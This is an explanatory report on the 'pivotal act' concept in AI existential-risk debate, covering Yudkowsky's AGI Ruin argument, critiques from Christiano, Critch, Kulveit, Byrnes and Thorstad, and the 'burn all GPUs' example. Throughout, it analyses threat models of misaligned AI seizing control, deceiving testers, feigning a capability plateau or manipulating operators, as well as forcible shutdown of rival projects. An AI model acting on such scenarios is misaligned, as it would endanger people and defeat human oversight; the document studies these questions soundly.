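# Pivotal acts, and whether advanced AI can be steered without one

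## What a pivotal act is

A pivotal act is an action that decisively improves humanity's long-run prospects, or greatly raises the chance of a good outcome. People use the term in the debate over whether advanced AI will destroy humanity, where the action usually involves a powerful AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, introduced the term.

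The idea of a pivotal act responds to a scenario in which several developers are working towards AI far more capable than any human, and the first to succeed builds a system that does what its makers intend. The other projects continue, some of them less carefully, and a few months or years later any of those may switch on a system that pursues something nobody intended and that nobody can stop. The first developer's care does not prevent this. Yudkowsky and those who share his view conclude that the first developer has to use its head start, and probably its AI, to do something large enough to change where the world is heading.

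Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do. A superintelligence far exceeds the best humans at practically every intellectual task. Alignment means getting an AI to pursue what its developers or users intend, and an AI that pursues something else is misaligned. The acute risk period is the time during which some developer could build a misaligned superintelligence and nothing reliably prevents it. The period does not end when one developer succeeds at alignment, because others can still fail.

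### A guarded definition

On the *Pivotal act* page of Arbital, a website of explanatory articles that he helped found, Yudkowsky defines pivotal acts as actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Nobody can check a claim about effects that far away, so the figure mainly conveys that the effect must be very large. A more usable definition on the same page covers good events that guarantee a win or drastically raise its probability, so an act can be pivotal without settling the outcome.

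The page marks the term as "guarded", meaning that people should resist stretching its definition. Yudkowsky expected the temptation to come from researchers with projects to defend. Suppose a funder worried about human extinction offers grants for "AI safety". A paper on how self-driving lorries will put drivers out of work is far easier to finish than one on controlling something smarter than its makers. The applicant can then argue that unemployment slows economic growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile to one another, and that hostile countries find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. Each of these claims may be true, but lorry drivers' jobs are one of a great many influences on economic growth, and growth is one of many influences on peace. Almost any decent piece of work contributes to some broad good in this way, so if that were enough to qualify, the term would no longer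 distinguish pivotal acts from other useful work.

In one of the page's real candidates, an AI scans the brains of some fifty researchers and runs them as computer simulations, much faster than real time, so that they can work on alignment without hurry. This is called "uploading". The researchers might still fail, but there would be no uploads without the AI, so the whole effect traces back to one act. Yudkowsky thinks that effect could by itself decide whether the future keeps nearly all of its possible value or nearly none.

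Whether an event counts as a pivotal act depends much more on the size of its effect than on the kind of intervention. For example, the page lists versions of human intelligence enhancement among the potential pivotal acts, the events that do not qualify and the borderline cases. Enhancement strong enough to make the best enhanced people clearly smarter than anyone alive is a potential pivotal act. An expensive, unreliable method that adds the equivalent of five IQ points, and fails on people who are already very bright, does not qualify. A widely used gene therapy that brings everyone up to at least the equivalent of IQ 120 is borderline, presumably because it would help many people without producing anyone more able than today's best researchers.

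The list of non-examples includes making a billion dollars on the stock market, proving the Riemann hypothesis (a conjecture about prime numbers), and curing cancer, which comes with the remark "good for you, but it didn't resolve the alignment problem".

That last event has since happened. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The theorem doesn't align an AI or stop anyone from developing one, so it still belongs where Yudkowsky had put it. He was nevertheless alarmed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes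 him calling it the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and comparing the announcement to a private company producing a million tons of enriched uranium. Williams also allows that the ability behind the proof may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. Both views concern the system that found the proof and what such systems may do next, rather than any effect of the theorem on AI developers.

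A unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies is the hardest item to classify. Arbital calls it borderline without giving a reason. Yet the list of potential pivotal acts includes an AI that prevents all hostile superintelligences from arising, even if only temporarily. If temporary prevention by an AI qualifies, equally effective temporary prevention by a government should too. The difference can only be a doubt about whether inspectors and laws would be as reliable, which is a judgement about institutions that the definition doesn't cover. Yudkowsky concedes something close to this when he writes that solid numbers for the effect of each intervention would make sorting them unnecessary, though he doesn't expect anyone to have those numbers.

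### How the usage moved

An earlier version of the page used "pivotal" for events that make a large difference in either direction, and its first example was a misaligned AI taking over the universe. This made questions like "How difficult is a pivotal act?" ambiguous, because destroying the world looks much easier than saving it. In November 2021, with Yudkowsky's agreement, an editor rewrote the page so that "pivotal" meant only good events. The editor used "existential catastrophes" for the bad ones and "astronomically significant events" for both.

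*“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, dates the Arbital article to 2015 but wider discussion of the term only to 2020 and after, with a jump in 2021 when MIRI published a series of conversations about AI risk. The post's author suspected that most people had picked up the meaning from context and never read the article. Some had begun to apply the term to anything that would delay AGI by a few years or decades. The author objected to this usage, and a commenter added a qualification that a six-year delay is enough if someone also has a plan that succeeds given six years. Without such a plan, a delay only postpones the danger.

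Other readers wanted to drop the term altogether. One complained in the same discussion that it divides a continuous range of actions into two categories and encourages people to imagine heroic feats, when the safety of something like a nuclear power station comes mostly from many layers of protection. The post's author was himself unsure about the all-or-nothing framing, and replied that people who reject the concept should stop using the term rather than dilute it. He wanted to keep the question of whether a set of plans, added together, gets the world out of the acute risk period.

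Meanwhile, many writers had narrowed the meaning. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch criticised people who argue that the best or only way to reduce the risk is for a team with an aligned AGI to shut down all other AGI projects by force, even if without violence. In much of the later debate, "pivotal act" means just this kind of shutdown. The narrowing is understandable, because forcing rivals to stop is the most direct response to the careful first developer's situation. Yudkowsky's usual example is burning all the specialised chips that AI runs on. But not everyone adopted the narrower meaning. Critch's sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, explained the term as a single, large, world-changing act, and a comment on the sequel suggested fast simulations of human thinkers as a pivotal act that leaves everyone's chips intact.

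This report uses "pivotal act" in the wide sense, the one used on Arbital since 2021, and uses "shutting down rival projects" for the forcible kind alone. The distinction matters because someone can show that attacking other people's data centres is reckless and illegal without showing anything about uploading or intelligence enhancement.

### A task large enough to matter

The concept is also useful in AI design. It is easy to build a perfectly safe AI if it doesn't need to accomplish anything. Arbital's examples are Google Maps and a rock with a sum painted on it. Building an AI that can do anything and can be trusted to do only good may be too hard for anyone. Researchers working on "limited AI" therefore look for a task that is big enough to be pivotal but narrow enough that an AI built for it would be much safer to make. Such tasks are hard to find because most tasks of that size seem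 to need general intelligence.

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* page describes the kind of system Yudkowsky had in mind. It carries out people's orders, each of which it can complete with a bounded amount of effort. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system a genie, and contrasts it with a sovereign, an AI that acts on its own in pursuit of long-term goals. A genie can stop and ask its users what they meant, and its makers can limit its power to what the job requires. They also have less to explain to it. Describing how to cure cancer without killing the patients is hard, but probably easier than describing everything that human beings value. The page estimates that this reduces the difficulty from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

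In the comments beneath the page, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano disputed even that, arguing that the restriction adds little safety and puts the AI at a large disadvantage. He said that a genie must wait for a human at every medium-term or long-term decision, so it will fall far behind an AI that predicts what the human would have said and acts on the prediction. Yudkowsky thought it more likely than not that a sovereign is much harder to build, but he gave some probability to the view that nearly all the difficulty lies in getting an AI to do anything one specifies at all. If that view is right, choosing a narrow task saves almost no work, and the case for limited AI largely fails.

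MIRI (2017) fitted the limited system into a larger scheme, in a strategy statement that accompanied a fundraising drive. The method was to start from a good long-run future and ask, step by step, what would most likely have come just before it:

- People reach a good future after a stable period, in which they can work out at leisure what such a future would contain.
- The stable period can start only once someone has ended the acute risk period, because MIRI expected irreversible choices made under severe time pressure to turn out catastrophically.
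- Ending the acute risk period takes some new technology, and the likeliest way to get it soon enough is to have a task-directed AGI carry out a fairly small set of scientific and engineering jobs.
- That AGI should be a "minimal aligned AGI", with the least capability that will do the work, since every further ability is one more thing to align.
- Only a project with a technical lead, tight security, trustworthy leadership and a detailed understanding of how its system solves problems could build such an AGI.
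- The understanding depends on an earlier choice by leading researchers to favour designs that people can understand and align.

In this scheme, the pivotal act is ending the acute risk period. MIRI did not believe any existing project met its conditions. The chain starts from the assumption that things went well and works backwards, so it contains no estimate of the odds.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI corrected two misreadings of the list in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*. Some readers took the list for MIRI's plan to build an AGI, when it described what would surprise MIRI least in a world where things turned out well. Others read "minimal aligned" as "minimally aligned" and thought MIRI was telling developers to build a weak system instead of doing safety work. Bensinger wrote that developers should do both, and that a good design should fail safely even if the system turns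 out much smarter than they intended. MIRI has since changed its strategy, as it explained in a 2024 update.

### Older relatives

Bostrom had been writing about a related idea, the singleton, for some years before Arbital existed. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which can fend off any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain. Examples include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a friendly superintelligence that nobody could challenge. All of these could solve problems of global coordination, including dangerous arms races. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. In one route he described, a breakthrough in AI gives one agency a decisive lead, which it uses to keep everyone else from catching up.

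Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The concept overlaps with those of a singleton and a pivotal act, but a decisive strategic advantage is a position somebody holds, a singleton is a way of organising the world, and a pivotal act is something somebody does. Shutting down every rival project against its owners' will probably requires a decisive strategic advantage or something close to it, and whoever goes on enforcing the ban would look much like a singleton, at least where AI is concerned. Uploading fifty researchers need not involve either. A singleton could also arise without a pivotal act, for instance if all advanced societies slowly came to hold the same values.

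Bostrom warned that a bad singleton would make its whole civilisation bad, because it would have no neighbours to overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or set it an example, as a badly run country does. The same worry applies to any pivotal act that puts one group in charge, and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, addressed it in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022). Soares would have preferred a competent worldwide collaboration but did not expect one. He argued that whoever performs the act should use it only to remove the immediate danger, then hand the larger questions to some process that leaves room for moral progress and does not fix anyone's present opinions in place. He was fairly confident that they would do this, partly because he thought that people able to solve alignment would also tend not to want to rule.

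That is a guess about character, and much depends on it. Arbital lists temptation as the obvious disadvantage of a task-directed AGI. The makers of a sovereign face temptation mainly while they are building the system, but a genie keeps taking orders, so its users can be tempted for as long as they have it.

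## Why small steps are said not to change the outcome

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 points about why he expects AGI to kill everyone. Most concern the technical difficulty of alignment. Points 3 to 9 and point 11 contain the case for a pivotal act. In them he responds to the suggestion that, if aligning a superintelligence is so hard, developers should build weaker systems that are safe and useful, and improve the odds a little at a time.

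Yudkowsky set a low bar for success. He would accept an AGI that carries out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thought the problem soluble in principle, and guessed that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build an aligned superintelligence in about six months. What he doubted was that anyone would manage it in time and at the first attempt. His argument runs roughly as follows:

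1. Developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, because a misaligned system at a dangerous level of ability kills everyone and leaves nobody to try again.
2. The ability to build such a system spreads. Two years after the leading developer has it, five others will, and later builders need a smaller and smaller share of the world's compute.
3. If the strongest developers hold back, they postpone the danger without removing it.
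4. A system too weak to be dangerous doesn't stop other people from building a strong one.
5. Somebody therefore has to use an AI to do one very large thing that prevents everyone else from building a misaligned AGI.
6. No weak pivotal act exists. Nothing that an AI can do while it is still passively safe (too weak to do great harm, whatever its aims) would be enough.
7. An AI that can perform a sufficient act can also kill everyone, so its makers have to run it in a dangerous regime and rely on its design to keep them alive.

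Step 5 is an inference from steps 1 to 4. The other steps make claims about computers, developers and governments that evidence could disprove, although parts of steps 1 and 4 are true by definition.

Two months later, *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) recorded how far eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, agreed with each point. They agreed that somebody has to end the acute risk period. But the need for a pivotal act was among the points they disagreed with most, because they took the phrase to mean a sudden unilateral move by a few people. They were divided on whether the world can refrain from building AGI, whether weak systems are enough, whether a weak pivotal act exists, and whether a pivotal act requires a dangerous system. The ratings are only a rough guide, because respondents often accepted a point as worded while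 rejecting what it implied about the risk, and all eight worked for the same company.

### One critical try and a time limit

As one of the DeepMind researchers remarked, the claim about the critical try is hard to dispute if "dangerous" just means that failure causes extinction. How much developers can learn before that try is an empirical question. Yudkowsky accepted that they can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, but he expected many of the worst problems to appear only in strong ones. For example, a system may have no reason to plan to remove its programmers until it has a realistic chance of succeeding.

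In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano agreed that there will be a critical try but thought that researchers can learn a great deal beforehand. They can build and study small models of alignment failure, and they already have standards for understanding how an AI works that their tools can't yet meet. He worried that companies can sell valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to stop and solve it. He thought this made the institutional problem vastly harder but affected the scientific one much less.

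Later experience fits both views. Hubinger (2025) judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned", but he titled the document, which he first wrote for colleagues at Anthropic, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. Good behaviour in a system that couldn't overpower its makers is only weak evidence that a system able to do so would also behave well.

The claim that capability spreads is entirely empirical. Yudkowsky's two reasons for it were that the chips are everywhere and that researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He offered no calculation for his estimates of two years and five other developers. The previous September, he had talked with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was more hopeful about alignment, about a window of three months to two years during which only a few actors would have AGI. Yudkowsky called this the best case (Ngo and Yudkowsky,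 2021). How long the window lasts depends on how fast the cost of a given ability falls and how well the leaders guard their methods. If it lasted twenty years, the argument would be much less urgent.

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argued that the basic danger is the power that superintelligence confers, along with the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, whether or not any system escapes control. If he is right, the spread of superintelligence could be catastrophic even if alignment succeeds and every system obeys its owner. This strengthens Yudkowsky's second step, but it also makes the pivotal act harder, since the act would have to deal with misuse by people as well as misaligned machines.

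Yudkowsky wrote that restraint by powerful actors only delays the danger unless progress in both hardware and software comes to a severe halt across the whole Earth. An agreement that achieved and sustained such a halt would do what he wants a pivotal act to do, but he didn't expect one. Christiano also regarded "don't build powerful AI" as a difficult policy, because it needs a kind of cooperation between countries that has often failed even when the stakes were clearer and the temptation to cheat was smaller. Some of the DeepMind researchers were less sure, and one thought that cooperation among Western laboratories was feasible and might be enough to end the acute risk period, or at least to buy time. Yudkowsky's critics therefore share much of his pessimism about cooperation but are much less inclined to treat a delay as worthless.

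### From weak systems to a large act

Yudkowsky's example of a passively safe object was a sponge. He argued that building one would not stop Facebook AI Research, his example of a careless runner-up, from destroying the world six months later.

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argued that even powerful, well-behaved AGIs would often fail to protect people from bad ones, because attack may be easier than defence and people may not trust the good systems enough to give them the access and resources they need. Byrnes doubted that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve this.

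Unlike a sponge, however, a weak system can act through people. Three of the DeepMind researchers rejected the claim that weak AI is insufficient, one of them because weak AI might help humans cooperate. Christiano thought it very unlikely that the first system able to overpower humanity with molecular machines would arrive in a world like today's. He argued that by then other AI systems would either have killed people in more boring ways or have radically advanced human research and development. A careless developer who arrives late might face much better defences than an early one.

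Many weak systems might together remove a danger that no single one could, just as many sandbags can hold back a flood. To conclude that a single large act is necessary, Yudkowsky therefore also needs the claim that useful small contributions are too few, too short-lived or too easily bypassed to add up.

Yudkowsky made the sweeping claim that no weak pivotal acts exist, and he gave two arguments for it. The first is that people have looked for such an act and nobody has named one. The second is that if humans could perform the act without AI, they could do it now, and if they can't, they must need an AI that can work out things they couldn't, which means the AI isn't weak.

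The dilemma leaves out at least two possibilities. An AI might be no cleverer than a competent engineer but cheap enough to run in a hundred thousand copies, so it could do work that people understand but could never hire enough people to do. Or an act might be politically impossible today but become possible once AI systems have frightened enough governments. Yudkowsky partly answered the second possibility by arguing that other developers don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as those who would try to stop them. But this is an estimate of political strength, which can change without any change in the AI. One of the DeepMind researchers thought the solution might not involve deploying AI at all.

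Ngo and Yudkowsky considered a good test case, an AI that only proves theorems. Yudkowsky said that if such a system could save the world, building it would immediately become the obvious line of research. He imagined aliens who would hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of one theorem slightly beyond human reach. In that case, he thought, a fairly shallow system with a huge memory and a deep search might be enough. Without the aliens, as he pointed out on Arbital, there is no obvious way to save the world by learning that a particular theorem can be proved.

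The last step in the argument is that an AI capable enough for a pivotal task is also dangerous. Yudkowsky argued that skills can't be confined to their intended use, so a system that learns to drive red cars will also be able to drive blue ones, even if its makers get it to refuse. He compared an AGI at work on a pivotal task to a nuclear core, which stays safe only as long as people maintain the right design. This limits what the narrow tasks described on Arbital can achieve, because restricting an AI's task doesn't restrict its abilities.

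Training adds another difficulty, because a developer can let a system fail a million times in a simulation but can't let it fail a thousand times at destroying the world's AI chips without people noticing. The system has to learn where failure does little harm, then succeed in very different conditions. Christiano replied that this misdescribes how AI will take on large projects. He expected developers to train systems on many smaller tasks with quick feedback, then combine those abilities in big collaborations that begin with many humans and gradually automate. On his account, no system has to go straight from safe training to the pivotal task. Experiments would have to show whether well-tested small skills stay safe when combined into a very large one, and neither man had experimental evidence.

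### A deck of cards

Arbital presents the case against small steps as a card game. Most of the deck is ordinary cards, but a few are aces, which stand for superintelligences, red for good and black for bad. The dealer turns over cards until an ace appears or another card permanently stops the game.

Yudkowsky was answering people who say that companies will build voice assistants, because consumers want them, and leave general AI alone. In his card-game analogy, general AI is an ace, and a red ace is a good outcome. A voice assistant is an ordinary card, and the dealer turns over the next one after it. A joker that permanently kept all aces from appearing would matter enormously, though not necessarily for the better. A card that raised the share of red among the remaining aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal even though the game continues. A card that raised the chance of a red ace from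 50% to 51% would be very welcome, but Yudkowsky did not count it as pivotal. Dealing 1% more slowly would be neither pivotal nor disastrous.

The game is easy to put into numbers. The following figures are this report's own illustration, and nobody should read them as estimates. Suppose that each card is a good superintelligence with probability *g*, a bad one with probability *b*, and otherwise neither. The good one can come first on the first card, or on the second after a blank, or on the third after two blanks, and so on:

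*g* + (1 − *g* − *b*)*g* + (1 − *g* − *b*)²*g* + … = *g*/(*g* + *b*)

With *g* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.09, the chance of a good outcome is 10%, and the first ace turns up after ten cards on average. If the dealer slows from one card a month to one a year, the average wait grows from ten months to ten years. The extra time is worth having, but the chance of a good outcome is still 10%.

Now suppose that some measure, perhaps an inspection scheme or a better training method, cuts *b* by 37%. The chance of a good outcome rises to 15%, which nobody would call pivotal. But if people find more measures of the same strength, and each cuts whatever bad probability the others have left, the result changes a great deal:

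| Lasting, independent measures | Bad probability per card | Chance that the good one comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.090 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.057 | 15% |
| 3 | 0.023 | 31% |
| 5 | 0.0089 | 53% |
| 10 | 0.00089 | 92% |

Ten unremarkable measures achieve as much as the card that Arbital calls pivotal, because each multiplies the odds of a good outcome by about 1.6, and together they multiply the odds by roughly 100.

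This result depends mostly on the measures being lasting and independent. If all ten take effect at once but lapse after five cards, the chance of a good outcome is only about 14%, because the game will probably still be going when they end. If they last but all depend on the same thing, such as one government's continued interest, and that thing has an even chance of failing at the start, the chance of a good outcome is about 51%. Yudkowsky could accept every figure in the table and still argue that no such ten measures exist.

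The game also favours his side by assuming that the deck stays the same while everyone waits. Slower dealing makes no difference only under that assumption. If alignment researchers use the extra time to raise *g* from 0.01 to 0.03, the chance of a good outcome rises from 10% to 25% with no change in *b*. So the card game can't show that small steps or delays are useless. The disagreement is about whether enough measures exist, whether they last and compound, and whether people use a delay to make good outcomes more likely.

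### Christiano's many contributions

Christiano called the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided, though he agreed with Yudkowsky about much else, including that there is a good chance powerful AI will irreversibly disempower humanity. He described three ways aligned AI systems can reduce the danger from unaligned ones. They can advance alignment research, produce convincing demonstrations of the risk, and use up "free energy", his term for the opportunities an unaligned AI would otherwise exploit to grow explosively. For example, if aligned systems have already found the software flaws and taken the profitable business, an unaligned AI that arrives later has fewer ways to grow.

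In terms of the card game, better alignment research raises *g*, a convincing demonstration lowers *b* by persuading developers to stop, and using up the free energy turns some black aces into ordinary cards. No single contribution has to be pivotal. Christiano thought that looking for one great act leads to unrealistic stories about the future and unrealistic ideas of what AI laboratories should do.

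He was particularly doubtful about acts that need a decisive strategic advantage. A laboratory with enough power to restrict everyone's computers could also dictate a new world order, and existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He conceded that restricting computers by ordinary political means would be an unusual success historically, but still thought it much more likely than Yudkowsky thought humanity's survival was overall. Critch made the related objection in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that a laboratory that plans to shut down its rivals frightens them into racing.

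Christiano acknowledged that he stated most of his disagreements without arguing for them. Each of his three contributions could also fall short. A demonstration may fail to convince governments, or it may convince some that they must build the AI first. AI-assisted research speeds up AI as well as alignment, so it may bring the risks sooner even as it reduces them. Christiano established that the need for one pivotal act doesn't follow from the rest of Yudkowsky's argument, but he didn't show that the alternatives would together be enough.

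The two men also disagreed about plans. *AGI Ruin* ends with the claim that a world on course to survive would have had a written, public plan for decades. In such a world, people would look for flaws in their own proposals without waiting for Yudkowsky to point them out, and half of those who went into string theory would have gone into alignment instead. He saw no such plan and concluded that our world does not look like one that will survive.

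Nobody can observe surviving worlds to check Yudkowsky's claim that they have a plan. Christiano doubted that they have one in Yudkowsky's sense, and thought Yudkowsky lacked an accurate picture of what successful plans look like in practice. The DeepMind researchers also counted the claim among those they disagreed with most. But Christiano agreed that no current plan was very likely to work without a lot of revision, and that a clearer one would help if the problem turned out to be severe and arrived quickly. The lack of a plan is a reasonable worry. To treat it as a sign of doom, one would need to know how often people have solved large problems without a plan, and Yudkowsky gave no figure.

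### Cliffs and slopes

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, thought that much of this dispute comes from a habit of mind. In *Continuity Assumptions* (2022), he contrasted people who expect a cliff in AI progress with people who expect a slope, possibly a very steep one. Those who expect a cliff sort everything into two categories. In their view, weak systems can't kill anyone or help with alignment, while strong systems could help but will kill everyone by default. Acts are either weak or pivotal. Kulveit argued that people who divide one quantity this way tend to divide others the same way. He counted thirteen of Yudkowsky's points that depend heavily on this division, including the critical try, the uselessness of weak systems, the need for a pivotal act and the absence of weak pivotal acts.

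If AI capabilities improved gradually, some systems would be slightly better than people at certain kinds of research but still bad at planning a massacre. Kulveit gave the example of a developer who constantly tests a model on "tripwires", tasks that reveal a talent for deception. If that talent grows gradually, the developer will see clumsy deception before skilled deception. That gives researchers something to experiment on and alarming evidence to show other people. Gradual progress may also let them align a system about as capable as themselves, then use it to help align the next. Kulveit didn't think this solves alignment. People could align every individual system almost perfectly and still end up powerless in a world they no longer understand.

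One commenter objected that an algorithm could go from the level of a small child to superintelligence in 24 hours, which would be continuous but too fast for the continuity to help. Kulveit answered that a sensible developer would watch the process and stop it at roughly human level, perhaps because an earlier, smaller disaster had taught people to be careful. Another reader asked how the developer would know when to stop if a misaligned system could pretend to have reached a plateau.

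Byrnes made a criticism in the same discussion that is more damaging because it doesn't depend on how fast AI improves. At some level of capability, an AI that escapes control can kill everyone, and at another, people can use an AI to perform a pivotal act. Byrnes read Yudkowsky as claiming that AI reaches the first level before the second. If so, slow, smooth progress only lengthens the period when AI is too dangerous to run safely and too weak to perform a pivotal act. Anyone who believes in a weak pivotal act has to claim the opposite order, and the obvious way to support that claim is to name such an act.

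There is some reason to expect that an AI would become dangerous before it could perform a pivotal act. An AI that can disable all its makers' rivals must be able to overcome people who resist, and most of the skills involved would also serve an attack on everyone. The order is less clear for acts that don't require defeating anyone, such as giving researchers more time to think. The level of capability at which an AI could kill everyone also depends on how well people have defended themselves. Kulveit suggested steering towards a future in which no single AI ever reaches that level. Byrnes's own paper gives grounds to doubt that people can stay ahead in this way, but if they could, the dangerous level would keep rising as AI systems improved.

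So gradual AI progress does not refute the claim that there are no weak pivotal acts. It is a stronger objection to the inference that only one large act can help, because it gives people more chances to intervene and more time to see what works.

### Risk has to stay low

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad considered the value of reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. He showed that, under simple assumptions, reducing this risk does not become more valuable as the risk rises, though many people assume it does. At first, this conclusion looks like support for Yudkowsky.

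In his basic model, which he took from the philosopher Toby Ord, every century has the same value *v* and the same probability *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one, because humanity is unlikely to last long. If the risk is 0.1%, the future is worth nearly a thousand.

If someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves all later risks as they were, the chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Survival secures this century and the expected future after it, which together are worth *v*/*r*. Multiplying the two cancels *r*, so the cut is worth *fv*. Halving the risk therefore gains half the value of one century, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. When the risk is higher, the same fractional cut prevents more of it, but there is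 less expected future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly.

The same algebra works for periods of any length. If the danger from AI were the same every year forever, a measure that halved it for one year would be worth half a year of human existence. For eight billion people, that is a great deal by ordinary standards. Thorstad disputes only the claim that such measures are astronomically valuable, so his result doesn't show that anyone should neglect them.

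Lasting measures are worth more, though less than one might expect. Thorstad calculated that, from a starting risk of 20% per century, cutting the risk by 10% in every future century is worth five-ninths of a century, and cutting it by 90% is worth 45 centuries. Permanently eliminating all existential risk would have infinite value in the model, but he knew of no proposal that could do it.

The result changes if humanity is living through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", a period of high risk that gives way to lasting safety for those who survive it. Let the period last *N* centuries, and let *S* be the value of the safe future afterwards. A cut of *f* in this century's risk is then worth

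*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *fr*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹*S*

The first term is what people gain during the perils, and it is always less than one century. The second is the increased chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of being safe. If the risk is 20% per century during the perils and 0.1% afterwards, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 16 centuries if the perils last two centuries, but less than half a century if they last twenty. The cut is also worth much less if the later risk is 1% instead of 0.1%.

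Thorstad compared two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. The first faces it for a weekend and can expect a long life afterwards, so it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving until Monday. The second faces it for a year, will almost certainly die whatever anyone does, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

It is hard to explain why the risk would fall so far. People who think it is high usually blame powerful new technology, and future technology will be more powerful still. Thorstad examined the hope that humanity will grow wiser, and found that its supporters hadn't explained how wisdom could reduce the risk by nearly enough. He took Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model more seriously. In that model, richer societies spend more and more of their resources on safety. But it treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the risks that worry people most come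 from technology, sometimes including safety technology. For example, a machine that can deflect an asteroid away from the Earth can also deflect one towards it. Yudkowsky similarly objects in the last step of his argument that an AI strong enough to protect the world could also endanger it.

Thorstad explicitly left unanswered one argument for a time of perils, which is that AI may end it by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every existential risk. Bostrom calls such an entity a singleton, and some people want something close to this from a pivotal act. Thorstad's result therefore applies to any act, large or small, after which the danger returns, and not to pivotal acts in particular. It is equally compatible with many institutions together achieving a low level of risk.

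Arbital's card-deck analogy assumes that a good superintelligence would end the danger permanently, since the game ends when someone draws a red ace. If that superintelligence could later lose control, or its owners could misuse it, the danger would return.

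## Destroying rival AI hardware

"Burn all GPUs" is Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act, and probably the one his critics attack most often. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the standard chips for training and running AI. In *AGI Ruin*, he wrote that he doesn't advocate burning them, and called the example a "mild overestimate" of how powerful an act would have to be to stop anyone else from destroying the world in six months or three years. He had explained the choice in a September 2021 discussion with Ngo, where they considered a version in which self-replicating molecular machines spread through the open air and melt every GPU and nothing else.

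Yudkowsky has a different act in mind, which he declines to name, and he thinks an AI would be easier to align for that act. He expects people to find it just as unacceptable, because every pivotal act he knows of lies outside the Overton window, the range of policies that mainstream politics is willing to discuss. The GPU example lets him discuss the power required and the political problem, while truthfully telling anyone who is outraged that he has no such plan. He also uses the example to test alignment proposals, and he argued that many clever ones fail when someone asks how to apply them to a system that could shut down all the GPUs in the world.

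Yudkowsky agrees that the example is absurd, so pointing this out doesn't refute him. His argument depends on every sufficient act requiring roughly as much power as this one, which the example can't establish. The best evidence would be the easier act he has in mind, but he won't describe it, so nobody can assess it.

Burning every GPU once would not be enough. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that destroying every chip factory on Earth wouldn't be pivotal, because a generation later people would have rebuilt the factories, or found algorithms that could produce AGI on the old machines. Someone replied that if AI is going to kill everyone within six months to two years, another ten years would give researchers five to twenty times as long to solve alignment. To suspend AGI development indefinitely, the molecular machines would also have to stop people from building new systems out of networked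 GPUs.

### What the task demands of an AI

Nobody knows how to build such machines, so the AI has to invent them. Yudkowsky told Ngo that the AI would need to be noticeably better than humans at molecular engineering. If human ability were enough, he said, he would be gathering the smartest people he could find and attempting a pivotal act without AI.

In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021) discussed what kind of thinking the invention would take. Yudkowsky's list, which he kept vague to avoid helping AI developers, included throwing away generalisations that had worked before, finding new ways to represent a question, and working out which questions to ask. The AI would have to do this in unfamiliar fields, where simulating a billion practice examples would be impractical. He asked why a system that could do all this would fail to notice that the world contains humans, or the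 system itself.

They compared this with AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Yudkowsky thought that AlphaFold lacks the concepts that molecular engineering requires and cannot invent them. If the engineering posed no new kind of difficulty, he said, an equally safe successor could perhaps do it. Ngo found this fairly persuasive, but he expected people to find increasingly clever uses for narrow systems, such as training one to generate training data for another. Yudkowsky answered that a developer with too few examples to train a system directly also has too few to train a generator for it.

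Ngo had also raised the case of an AI that only writes a plan, which people then carry out. Yudkowsky saw no obvious gain in safety from having a person retype the AI's design before sending it to a laboratory. Ngo then asked whether training could produce a system that spends 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that an AI that designed molecular machines and spent 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators would be lethal.

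How dangerous the task is therefore depends on whether an AI can learn this kind of engineering without learning much else. Yudkowsky did not rule this out, and listed it among the more plausible miracles. He preferred an AI that thinks only about molecular engineering and never about minds, with an alarm that goes off if it starts to. Today's leading systems are far from that design, because they learn from vast amounts of human writing and know a great deal about people. Their success in mathematics doesn't settle the question, because both men expected mathematics to need less deep thought than science.

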